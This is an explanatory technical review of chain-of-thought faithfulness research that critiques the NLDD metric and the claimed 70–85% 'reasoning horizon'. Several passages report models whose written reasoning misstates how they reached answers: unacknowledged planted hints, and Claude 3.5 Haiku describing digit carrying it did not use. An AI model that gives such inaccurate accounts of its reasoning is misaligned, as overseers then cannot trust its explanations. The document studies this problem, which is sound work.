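# Reasoning horizons: how far into a chain of thought the steps still affect the answer

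## What it means for a reasoning step to affect the answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model often writes out before it answers a hard question. Writing it tends to make answers to multi-step problems more accurate, and people can read it to try to understand how the model reached its answer. But some of the steps may not affect the answer. A reasoning horizon is the point in the chain after which further steps seem to have little effect on the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) puts that point 70–85% of the way through the chain in three open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Other experiments give quite different figures, partly because they measure different things.

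In the same literature, "horizon" can also mean the length of a task. R-Horizon, a 2025 paper by Lu and colleagues that Ye and colleagues mention, concerns the "performance cliff" at which a model's accuracy drops as a task strings together more dependent parts. This kind of horizon does not indicate which steps of a given chain affected the answer.

### Tokens, logits and the answer margin

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Each token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. So when the model writes its answer, its input includes the whole chain of thought.

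*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes how information can get from the prompt to the answer either through the chain of thought or directly. The direct route causes most of the difficulty in interpreting experiments that test whether a reasoning step affects the answer.

A small problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, will serve as an example. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make? A model might write:

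- Step 1: Janet sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs a day.
- Step 2: She makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.
- Answer line: The answer is 18.

Suppose the correct answer, "18", is a single token with a logit of 12, and its strongest rival, "16", has a logit of 9. The answer margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus its strongest rival's, is 3, so the model favours 18 over 16 by e³, or about 20 to 1. If altering a step reduces the margin to 1, the odds fall to about 2.7 to 1, but the model still answers 18. An experimenter who checks only whether the answer changed would record no effect, even though the margin fell by two thirds.

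### Reliance and faithfulness

Causal reliance is how much the answer changes when the reasoning text changes. Faithfulness is how well the text describes the computation that produced the answer. Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean causal reliance, but a chain of thought can have either property without the other.

An answer can rely on a reasoning step even when the step isn't faithful. Suppose someone adds a note to Janet's problem saying that a neighbour wrongly thinks she makes $20, and the model writes "9 × 2 = 20" and answers 20. If an experimenter edits that line to read 22, the model may well answer 22, so the answer relies on the line. But the 20 came from the note, and the line presents it as the result of a multiplication. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a similar case with the perimeter of a triangle and cites measurements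 of how often models acknowledge such hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In the reverse case, a model works out 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18 internally as soon as it has read the question, then writes down those steps. The written steps accurately describe the model's computation, but if an experimenter changes the 9 to an 8, the model still answers 18 because it never needed the written figure.

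Barez and colleagues would not call that second chain faithful, because causal relevance is one of their conditions for faithfulness. A step that can be altered without changing the answer fails their definition, however accurate it is. Jia and colleagues also require three properties together. A chain is sufficient if little uncertainty about the answer remains given the chain (H(A | C) is low, for answer A and chain C). It is complete if the prompt P then adds almost no information about the answer (I(P; A | C) ≈ 0), and necessary if changing the chain changes the answer. They point out that the three are logically independent. For example, a chain can contain enough information to determine the answer even though changing it would not change the model's answer, and a chain can affect the answer while leaving out part of the prompt that also mattered.

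The narrower definition of faithfulness is more useful for thinking about horizons, because the tests below all change the text and check whether the answer changes, which gives evidence about how much the answer relies on the text. Whether the text describes the model's computation is harder to determine from outside. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table for rough sums with other addition features, but when asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying digits. Editing that description would not have revealed the lookup table.

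### Five tests on the egg problem

The table shows what a model would read in each test, after the question itself.

| Test | Text after the question | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate and force an answer | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 | Answers at once |
| Corrupt a step, keep the rest | 16 − 3 − 4 = 8; 9 × 2 = 18; The answer is 18 | Answers at once |
| Corrupt a step, cut what follows | 16 − 3 − 4 = 8 | Answers at once |
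| Corrupt a step, let the model continue | 16 − 3 − 4 = 8 | Writes the remaining steps, then answers |
| Delete a step | 9 × 2 = 18; The answer is 18 | Answers at once |

Truncating after step 1 leaves the model to double 9 by itself. If the forced answer is 18, the question and step 1 are together enough for this model. Step 1 may not have helped, though, because the model might have got 18 from the question alone. Testing that requires a cut before step 1. The model also may not have had the answer yet at the cut. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model makes a few more passes over the text between the cut and the answer, and can combine information as it does so. It could easily double 9 during those passes. A wrong forced answer suggests that the model needed some of the missing text, though the abrupt demand for an answer may also cause errors.

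In the second test, the model reads a false subtraction followed by a correct multiplication and a correct answer. If it answers 18, step 1 may not affect the answer, or the model may have copied 18 from later in the chain. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that on chains with an answer line, this test largely detects where the answer text sits. An answer of 16 would be stronger evidence that step 1 matters, because the false 8 would have changed the answer despite the two correct lines after it. Garcia also asks for a question-only control. If the model does as well with no chain, its robustness to a corrupted chain doesn't show whether the steps affect the answer.

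Cutting everything after the false step removes the lines the model could copy from. Ye and colleagues use this design and report the percentage of the clean answer margin lost, which they call normalised logit-difference decay (NLDD). On the egg problem, the margin for 18 could collapse because the 9 has become an 8 or because the multiplication is gone. Making the same cut after the true step 1 would separate these causes. Ye and colleagues concede that a margin that stays high is also ambiguous, because the model may rely little on the corrupted step or the steps before it may already have been enough.

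Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with part of this by testing each step in two settings and forcing an answer straight after it. First they leave the earlier steps intact. If the model still answers 18 when step 2 is changed to "9 × 2 = 20", it did not need the true step 2, since it could double the 9 in step 1. Then they put small random errors into the earlier steps, so that step 1 might read 16 − 3 − 4 = 10. If the model's confidence in 18 is now much higher with the true step 2 than with the false one, the model can get the answer from step 2 with little support from step 1. Their score for a step averages the sizes of its effects in the two settings. These effects often differ for the same step, so testing only with the earlier steps intact would miss steps that matter when the earlier ones contain errors.

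A model that continues from the false step "16 − 3 − 4 = 8" can do three main things, which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) labels propagate, self-correct and bypass. It can propagate the error by writing "8 × 2 = 16" and answering 16, self-correct by writing that the subtraction should give 9, or bypass the error by going on to "9 × 2 = 18" without comment. Propagation is good evidence that the later text builds on the written number. The other two outcomes are weaker evidence that it doesn't. As Xin (2026) explains in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, an arithmetic slip usually contradicts information still present in the question, so a capable model can recompute the figure. A model that repairs a false step may therefore still rely on that step when it is correct.

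Deleting a step doesn't give the model any false information, but it can hide the step's importance because chains repeat themselves. If step 1 is deleted, step 2 still contains both the 9 and the 18, and if step 2 is deleted, the answer line still gives the 18. Each step looks dispensable when tested alone, though the model might fail with all three lines missing. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on a single step in real chains often has no measurable effect, and therefore removes steps in groups.

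### A prefix that suffices and a step that does nothing

Two claims about the end of a chain are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. The first is that some prefix, meaning the opening steps up to some point, is enough for the model to give the right answer if stopped there. The second is that a later step has no effect, so changing only that step leaves the answer the same.

A step the model doesn't need may still change its answer. Suppose the model answers 18 when stopped after step 1, so the prefix is enough. If we then restore step 2 with an error, "9 × 2 = 20", leave out the answer line and ask again, the model may well say 20.

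The opposite combination can occur when the model cannot double 9 unaided and the chain has the check "9 + 9 = 18, so that is right" in place of the answer line. If either step 2 or the check is corrupted, the model can take 18 from the other, so changing one alone has no effect. Cutting the chain after step 1 removes both, and the model fails, so that prefix does not suffice.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) look for the shortest sufficient prefix, which is the fewest opening steps after which the model answers correctly when forced to answer. They count the rest of the chain as redundant. If the forced answer in a ten-step chain is first correct after step 2, the redundant share is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. Redundant here means that the model no longer needs the step to reach the answer. They treat whether the step was worth writing as a separate question. A check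 that finds no error changes nothing on this problem but might catch a mistake on the next. The definition does not require longer prefixes to keep giving the correct answer, so a lucky early guess would count. To test the stronger claim that a particular step is indispensable, they delete steps one at a time.

### The 2023 study that set the pattern

Most of these tests derive from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study by a team almost entirely at the AI company Anthropic. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on human feedback to be a helpful assistant. They gave it eight multiple-choice tasks, sampled 100 chains for each question and split them into sentences. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by present standards.

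In the early-answering test (the first in the table above), they cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, made the model answer at each cut, and recorded how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. In the added-mistakes test (the fourth), a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model then wrote a new continuation from that point.

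They summarised each test as an area over the curve (AOC). The curve shows the share of matching answers against how much of the original chain the model saw, and the AOC is the area between that curve and 100%. The AOC is 0 if the answer never changes. It is larger when the answer differs more often or keeps differing until later in the chain.

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
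|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

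The main result is the large difference between tasks. The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks where it had the least effect. The model may already have known the science answers, and Lanham and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation. However, the tasks where the chain changed more answers were not consistently the ones where it improved accuracy more. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only a percentage point. The AOC is higher for added mistakes than for truncation on every task, perhaps because a mistake can mislead the model while truncation only removes information, and perhaps in part because sampling a new ending to the chain can change the answer by chance.

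Lanham and colleagues called reasoning "post-hoc" if the model produced it after the conclusion was settled, and treated a low AOC as a sign of this. They held that there is less reason to trust post-hoc reasoning, but did not claim that it must be unfaithful. They also acknowledged that they had no independent view of the model's internal process to check the text against.

Their best-known finding is that larger models give less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, which in the terms used here means that these models relied less on the chain. Using models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, they compared answers given with and without a chain, which is equivalent to early answering with the chain cut before its first sentence. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. On addition problems, whose difficulty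 they could set, answers with and without the chain agreed more often as models grew and as the sums got easier.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, qualified that conclusion by repeating the size comparison on three open model families. They found that weak models often pick the same letter whatever the options are, which makes their answers look unaffected by the chain. Correcting for this made small models look much less unfaithful, although reliance still fell with size in the Llama 2 family. The corrected measure also correlated closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74), so Bentham and colleagues doubted that it measured faithfulness. Xin found the opposite trend on a puzzle that models of up to 14 billion parameters could not solve without writing out the steps. On that puzzle, larger models followed a falsified step more often.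 The two results are compatible if reliance depends on how hard the task is for the model. For example, a large model can find Janet's $18 without the chain, which a small model may be unable to do.

Later researchers kept the basic interventions but began to score margins and probabilities as well as changed answers. They also used small classifiers called probes to read answers from a model's internal activations. The chains they worked with were much longer, averaging between 21 and 62 steps in Zhai and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics.

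## How normalised logit-difference decay scores a step

NLDD is the percentage of the answer margin lost when a chain is cut right after a false step. Ye and colleagues compute it for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma 2 on three tasks. GSM8K tests arithmetic. In Dyck-n, the model reads a string of nested brackets and must give the next closing bracket. In PrOntoQA, it must decide whether a statement follows from rules about made-up categories, such as "All zumpus are impus".

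### From a clean chain to a corrupted one

Ye and colleagues start with 100 clean chains per task and keep those where the model gives the right answer. The models may not have written these chains themselves. The researchers limit output to 30 tokens on GSM8K and 10 on the other tasks, which is enough for an answer but not for the 16 steps of a PrOntoQA chain.

From each clean chain they make up to five variants. Each variant has one false step, at a different position, and stops there. That gives at most 500 variants per task, or about 31 for each position in a 16-step chain if they are evenly spread. Their examples show what a corruption looks like in each task:

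| Task | True step | Corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-n | Gives the stack depth after an opening brace as 2 | Gives the depth as 1 |
| PrOntoQA | Counts all wumpuses as zumpuses | Counts none of them as zumpuses |
| GSM8K | Multiplies 15 by 2 to get 30 eggs | Gets 32 from the same multiplication |

Ye and colleagues intend each corruption to change the answer that the chain leads to. The arithmetic error does this, because any later step that uses the 32 will also be wrong. The other two may not. Stack depth is the number of brackets still open, but the next closing bracket depends on the type of the last one left open, so a model could use the false depth and still give the right bracket. In PrOntoQA, one example problem asks whether Sam is a wumpus, and the answer is False because the rules never lead from Sam's category to that one. Reversing a rule along the way leaves the answer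 False. A margin that stays high in such cases is weak evidence that the model does not use the step.

Two filters then remove corrupted texts that differ too much from the original. A corrupted text may differ in length by at most two tokens, and its perplexity may be at most 1.5 times that of the original on GSM8K, or 3.5 times on the other two tasks. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in a text, so a ratio of 1.5 means that this mean has fallen by a third.

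The perplexity filter is stricter on short texts, because perplexity averages over tokens. Suppose a wrong digit has a probability of 0.001 where the right digit had 0.99. The error roughly doubles the perplexity of a 10-token text, enough to fail the GSM8K limit, but raises that of a 20-token text by only about 40%, which is within the limit. Ye and colleagues also compute perplexity with whichever model they are testing. A model that is good at arithmetic will give a false sum a lower probability, so more of its variants may fail the filter, and the three models may be scored on different sets of errors.

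As a control, they also paraphrase steps without changing their meaning, and they do not apply the filters to these paraphrases. If a true paraphrase lowers the margin as much as a false step does, the error itself probably did not cause the loss.

### Turning logits into a percentage

The model reads the clean chain and, separately, each corrupted one. Each time, Ye and colleagues take the logits at the final position, from which the model would choose its next token. They first use the clean chains to work out how widely the model's logits usually vary:

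S = (1/M) × Σ σ(z_m)

Here z_m is the list of final-position logits for the m-th of M clean chains, and σ is the standard deviation of that list across the whole vocabulary. S is the average of these standard deviations. They then express the answer margin in units of S:

LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / S

More than one token can count as correct, since a vocabulary may contain "True" both with and without a leading space. The rival can apparently be any other token, including one that is not an answer. If cutting the chain makes another reasoning step more likely, the first word of that step could become the rival, and the margin would shrink even if the model still scored the right answer above every wrong one.

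The score is then:

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

Suppose the margin is 8 after the clean chain and 2 after the corrupted one, and S is 2. Then LD_clean is 4, LD_corrupt is 1, and NLDD is 100 × (4 − 1)/4 = 75%. If S is 4, the two LD values are 2 and 0.5, and NLDD is still 100 × (2 − 0.5)/2 = 75%.

S cancels out because it divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so only the clean margin normalises the score. S can matter only through a rule that drops any chain whose LD_clean has an absolute value below 0.000001.

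This weakens some of the reasons Ye and colleagues give for their design. They chose one fixed S over a separate value for each input to keep the score sensitive to the model's absolute confidence. But a fixed S cancels out, so a fall from 0.08 to 0.02 scores 75%, the same as a fall from 8 to 2. Usefully, two models get the same NLDD if one's logits are all exactly twice the other's.

### What the values mean

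A score of 0% means making the step false did not change the margin. At 100%, the margin has fallen to zero, so the correct token and its strongest rival are tied. Above 100%, the rival has the higher logit, and a model that always picks the most likely token will now write something else. For example, a fall from 8 to −2 scores 125%. A negative score means the margin grew, so a rise from 8 to 12 scores −50%.

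These readings assume a positive clean margin. The margin will usually be positive when the model answers correctly, but not always, because a model may write a dollar sign before the "18". The absolute value in the denominator keeps the sign of the score sensible when the clean margin is negative. If the margin goes from −2 to −4, dividing by −2 would give −100%, as though the corruption had helped, whereas dividing by 2 gives 100%, although this no longer indicates a tie. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses an absolute value in a similar formula for the same reason.

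Small clean margins cause a bigger problem. A loss of 2 from a clean margin of 8 scores 25%, but the same loss from a clean margin of 0.125 scores 1,600%. Keeping only correct answers does not exclude the second case, since any positive margin produces the right token. The 0.000001 rule is unlikely to exclude it either. Ye and colleagues run the models in bfloat16, a compact number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Two unequal logits in that range therefore differ by at least 0.125, so the rule would drop only exact ties.

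One such chain can dominate an average. Suppose the margin falls from 8 to 4 in nine chains, scoring 50% each, and from 0.125 to −1.875 in a tenth. The mean NLDD is 205%, although nine of the ten chains lost half their margin. Dividing the average loss by the average clean margin gives 53%. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), which studies edits to a model's internal activations, also normalises by dividing one average by another.

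### Answers longer than one token

The answers in Dyck-n and PrOntoQA are single tokens, but a GSM8K answer can take several. Ye and colleagues score only the first token as a proxy for the whole answer, so they don't have to generate the rest.

This can miss a changed answer completely. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits, so "18" becomes "1" followed by "8". In the egg problem from the previous section, changing 9 eggs to 8 should lead a model that follows the chain to answer 16, which also starts with "1". The first-token margin could therefore stay the same, giving an NLDD of about 0, even though the answer had changed from 18 to 16. A tokenizer that keeps "18" whole would not have this problem, so two models that respond identically to an error could get very different scores.

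Scoring the whole answer would fix this. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* adds up the log probabilities of every token in the target answer, including its end marker, and subtracts the corresponding total for a chosen alternative. With 18 and 16, the shared "1" cancels and the second digit decides the margin. But the experimenter has to choose the alternative beforehand, while Ye and colleagues' formula finds the strongest rival token automatically.

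### Where the measure comes from

The logit difference was already a common measure in activation patching, a method for finding which parts of a network matter to an answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" while the experimenter saves its internal activations. In the second, it reads "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component probably matters. Zhang and Nanda measure this movement as the change in the logit difference, which is the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome. They then divide the change by the gap in logit difference between the first two runs. A score of 0 means no movement,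 and 1 means the patch fully restored the original output.

They prefer this to measuring the probability of "Paris", partly because probability can miss components that push against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), also generally recommend continuous measures that are linear in the logits, because the same change in logits can have very different effects on probability. With two candidate tokens, for example, reducing the margin from 8 to 6 lowers the correct token's probability only from 99.97% to 99.75%, while reducing it from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from 73% to 27%. The logit difference falls by 2 both times. NLDD treats the two losses less evenly because it divides each by the clean margin, giving scores of 25% and 200%.

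*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already used a very similar score for activation patching, the "fractional logit difference decrease", where 0% means no change. The main difference is that Ye and colleagues change the text the model reads, not its activations.

Ye and colleagues credit the idea of normalising across models to *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024). The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) tests a ranking of which words matter most to a model's output. The experimenter removes or replaces the words one after another, in ranked order, and averages the change in output over all the stages. Edin and colleagues found that the score's possible range varies a lot between models. On the same dataset, one model's upper limit averaged 0.3 and another's 0.8, so a score of 0.25 would be high for the first model and low for the second.

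They show how this can happen with two small formulas, each with four inputs. In one, either member of a pair of inputs is enough to keep the output up. In the other, both members are necessary. Depending on the order of removal, the first formula can score anywhere from 0.325 to 0.6, and the second from 0.65 to 0.925. Even the worst ranking for the second formula beats the best ranking for the first. Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores possible for each model and input, and to rescale:

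Normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Zhang and Nanda's measure and normalised AOPC thus both use two reference points. NLDD uses only the clean margin and fixes the other end at zero, which can hide a large difference between models. For example, two models whose margins both fall from 8 to 7 after corruption have the same NLDD, 12.5%. If the first has a margin of 7 from the question alone, the corruption has removed everything the chain added. If the second has a margin of 0 without the chain, the corruption has removed only an eighth of what the chain added. The question-only control that Garcia asks for would distinguish the two models and would be easy to add to the procedure.

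### Can the scores be compared across models?

Ye and colleagues present NLDD as independent of a model's architecture. Cancelling a constant scale helps somewhat with this, but it also discards information about each model's confidence. For example, the score is 75% both when the margin falls from 8 to 2 and when it falls from 1 to 0.25. The first fall takes the odds for the correct token from about 3,000 to 1 down to 7 to 1, while the second takes them from 2.7 to 1 down to 1.3 to 1. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports probabilities alongside logits, in part because models often have logits on different scales.

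Gemma 2 presents a further difficulty, and Ye and colleagues included it partly as a test of whether NLDD holds up when a model rescales its outputs. The Gemma Team put a soft cap on the final logits:

capped logit = 30 × tanh(raw logit / 30)

The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out towards 1, so the cap leaves small logits nearly unchanged and squeezes large ones together below 30. Ye and colleagues used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which applies this cap to Gemma 2 with the same default of 30.

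The cap does not shrink all margins in the same proportion, and S cancels anyway. This weakens their argument that the scores stay comparable because the cap shrinks the margin and S in proportion, though they acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. Suppose the raw logits after the clean chain are 40 for the correct token and 20 for its rival. The table shows how the cap affects the score for three possible corruptions.

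| Raw logits after corruption (correct, rival) | NLDD without the cap | NLDD with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20 | 50% | 38% |
| 40, 30 | 50% | 62% |
| 35, 15 | 0% | −26% |

In the first row, the cap turns logits of 40, 30 and 20 into about 26.1, 22.8 and 17.5, so the margin falls from 8.6 to 5.4, a loss of 38%. In the second row, the raw margin shrinks by the same amount, but the capped margin falls by 62% because the rival's logit rises instead of the answer's falling. In the third, both logits drop by 5 and the raw margin stays at 20, but the capped margin grows. A score in Gemma 2 can therefore be negative even when the raw margin has not changed.

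The capped scores are valid because Gemma 2 computes its probabilities from the capped logits, so in the third row the odds in favour of the correct token do improve. The cap also keeps the logits in the same order, so a score of 100% still means a tie. But a score of 38% in Gemma 2 and a score of 50% in a model without a cap can reflect the same change in raw logits.

Raw logits of this size do occur. In activation-patching experiments on Gemma 2, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026, *Whose Effect Is It?*) found that the raw logits they compared had a median size of 1.4 times the cap, or about 42. At that size, the cap shrinks a small change in a raw logit to about a fifth. Their tasks were not chain-of-thought problems, so the median may differ for Ye and colleagues' chains. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recomputed their results without the cap, keeping the weights, inputs and internal states the same. This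 removed most or all of the difference between Gemma 2 and the other model families on five measures of how well a linear approximation describes the model's last stage. The same check would take little extra compute for NLDD, since the raw logits come from the same runs.

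## The horizon reported at 70–85% of the chain

Ye and colleagues define the reasoning horizon, k*, as the step where corruption costs the most margin on average:

k* = the step k > 1 with the highest mean NLDD

The paper leaves out the first step because an error there may disrupt how the model takes in the problem. Its main result is that the horizon, k*, falls 70–85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps have little effect on the answer or make it worse. The detailed results support this poorly. Only three of the nine horizons in the table are in that range, and the plot labels differ from the table for eight of the nine.

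### What corruption did to each model

The table shows the mean NLDD for each model and task, and how often the model answered correctly after clean and corrupted chains.

| Model | Task | Mean NLDD, % (95% interval) | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 96.7 (69.4 to 122.3) | 100 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PrOntoQA | 20.6 (18.5 to 23.1) | 100 | 92 |
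| Llama 3.1 8B | Dyck-n | 0.6 (−0.2 to 2.1) | 64 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | GSM8K | 96.1 (72.2 to 118.7) | 100 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | PrOntoQA | 84.3 (82.0 to 85.7) | 100 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Dyck-n | 8.0 (5.9 to 9.4) | 47 | 42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 61.5 (51.5 to 73.6) | 100 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | PrOntoQA | −52.5 (−58.0 to −46.5) | 99 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dyck-n | 12.4 (9.8 to 14.6) | 0 | 0 |

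On GSM8K, Llama lost 97% of its margin on average, almost enough for the right answer to tie with its rival. It still answered 75% of the problems correctly. A minority of very large losses could explain this. For example, if three quarters of the chains lost 40% of their margin and the rest lost 267%, the mean would be about 97%. The wide intervals on GSM8K also suggest the losses varied a lot.

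The models differ most on PrOntoQA, where the answer is True or False. DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing if the two answers are equally common, while Llama's hardly changed. Gemma's margin grew by about half on average. Ye and colleagues call this "anti-faithful" and argue that Gemma has already worked out the answer, so the chain only interferes. Their bar chart shows Gemma's accuracy falling from 99% to 78%, though they write in a caption that it improves when the reasoning is corrupted.

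The wording of the corrupted PrOntoQA steps might explain how the average margin could grow while accuracy fell. The false rules contain a negation ("No wumpus is a zumpus"), which could push Gemma towards "False" whatever the question. The margin would then grow on problems where the correct answer is False and shrink where it is True. Scoring the two kinds of problem separately would test this.

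Corruption had little effect on Dyck-n in any model, and Llama's interval includes zero. This may be because an incorrect stack depth does not necessarily change the answer.

### Nine horizons, two sets of numbers

Ye and colleagues give each horizon in a table and also print a value of k* on each plot of NLDD against step.

| Task (steps in chain) | Model | k* in their table | Share of chain | k* on their plot |
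|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8) | Llama | 6 | 75% | 4 |
| GSM8K (8) | DeepSeek | 5 | 62.5% | 5 |
| GSM8K (8) | Gemma | 6 | 75% | 4 |
| Dyck-n (12) | Llama | 11 | 92% | 6 |
| Dyck-n (12) | DeepSeek | 11 | 92% | 1 |
| Dyck-n (12) | Gemma | 9 | 75% | 8 |
| PrOntoQA (16) | Llama | 16 | 100% | 1 |
| PrOntoQA (16) | DeepSeek | 16 | 100% | 5 |
| PrOntoQA (16) | Gemma | 11 | 69% | 16 |

The horizons in the paper's table run from 62.5% to 100% of the chain. Their average, 82%, is within the reported range of 70–85%, but some individual results fall outside it. On PrOntoQA, the horizon for both Llama and DeepSeek is the last step, so neither model has a run of later steps with little effect on the answer.

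The plots don't support even the weaker claim that the peaks come late, though the table suggests it. If k* were equally likely to be any step after the first, the nine shares would average about 59%. Two of the plots mark step 1, which the definition excludes, and the horizons in the other seven average 59%, about what chance would give.

The paper has several other inconsistencies:

- The table gives GSM8K chains 8 steps, but the text puts the horizon at "step 5 of 6", and the plots also stop at 6. With six steps, the Llama and Gemma horizons would be the last step and DeepSeek's would be at 83%. Only two of the nine horizons would then be in the 70–85% range, and four would have nothing after them.
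- The text gives Llama an NLDD of 84.3 on PrOntoQA and DeepSeek 20.6, while both results tables have these the other way round. The tables are probably right, since corruption lowered DeepSeek's accuracy far more than Llama's.
- On Dyck-n, the main results table gives Llama 3.0 and DeepSeek 9.5, but the appendix gives 0.6 and 8.0. The main table's figures are outside the appendix's confidence intervals.
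- Ye and colleagues say that every NLDD score comes from chains after which the model answered correctly. Gemma's accuracy on Dyck-n is 0%, so it should have no score there at all.

Ye and colleagues repeat the 70–85% range in the abstract they later posted on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Recomputing k* from the scores at each step would show which set of horizons is right.

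### Why a peak is not a cut-off

Even a correct k* would not by itself show that later steps have no effect on the answer. Every list of scores has a highest value, so defining the horizon as the peak always yields one, including when corruption has almost no effect at any step. For example, Llama's mean score on Dyck-n is indistinguishable from zero, but Llama still has a horizon at step 11 on that task. Showing that the effect stops would require evidence that NLDD falls after the peak and stays low.

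Ye and colleagues describe the steps beyond k* as a zone where NLDD is below 20% of its peak. They also report that the steepest fall in NLDD from one step to the next was within one step of k* on every task. If their table is correct, this cannot be true for Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA. The table puts the peak for both models at step 16 of 16, so NLDD does not fall between steps 15 and 16, and the steepest fall can start no later than step 14.

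For Gemma on PrOntoQA, Ye and colleagues write that NLDD drops from −22.9 to −120.2 beyond k*. If −22.9 is the score at step 11, the peak is itself negative, and the horizon is the step where an error raised the margin least. The two figures may instead be averages over the steps up to k* and the steps after it. Eleven steps at −22.9 and five at −120.2 would average −53.3, close to the reported mean of −52.5. In that case the peak could be positive. On either reading, errors after the horizon changed the margin more than errors at or before it, so their effect was not small.

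Ye and colleagues also suggest that k* is the shortest chain with which the model can reliably do the task, and that the last 15–30% of a chain could therefore be cut. But a high NLDD at step 11 shows only that an error there is damaging, not that eleven correct steps are enough. Testing that would require cutting clean chains at k* and checking the answers.

### Three measurements inside the model

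Ye and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, mostly in the middle layer. One method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), tests whether corruption changes which problems have similar activations. The distance between two problems is 1 minus the correlation of their activations. Ye and colleagues computed these distances for clean chains and for corrupted ones, then correlated the two sets. A correlation of 1 would mean that corruption left the pattern of similarities unchanged. The averages were 0.55–0.57 on GSM8K, 0.42–0.48 on Dyck-n and 0.18–0.25 on PrOntoQA.

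The trajectory alignment score (TAS) is the straight-line distance between the model's first and last activations, divided by the total distance the activations travel from token to token. Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north covers 7 km but ends up 5 km from the start, for a score of 5/7, or 0.71. Llama's score fell steadily along the chain, which Ye and colleagues interpret as progressive refinement. But a random path's score also falls as the path grows longer, so the fall is weak evidence about reasoning.

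They say that a joint decline in NLDD, RSA and TAS would confirm k* as a real change in the computation, but their results don't show a joint decline. RSA stayed about the same across the horizon, and TAS hardly changed from the first step to the last in Gemma and DeepSeek. They take the stable RSA to mean that the models keep tracking the problem after the horizon without using that information. But their evidence for stability is mostly that the differences weren't statistically significant, and with at most a few dozen chains for each step on PrOntoQA, they could easily have missed a real change.

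Ye and colleagues also trained probes on the activations at the end of each step. The probes predict the final truth value on PrOntoQA, the type of arithmetic operation on GSM8K, and stack depth on Dyck-n. For Gemma, the Dyck-n probe was right 82% of the time, although the model answered 0% of the problems correctly. Ye and colleagues call this a "mapping gap" and conclude that Gemma represents the problem's structure but fails to turn it into an answer.

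That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The stack depth alone does not determine the closing bracket, and the chain already states the depth in steps such as "Seen '{', stack depth is 2." A probe applied to the end of that step may only be recovering the number stated there. Probing for the type of bracket the answer requires would be a better test.

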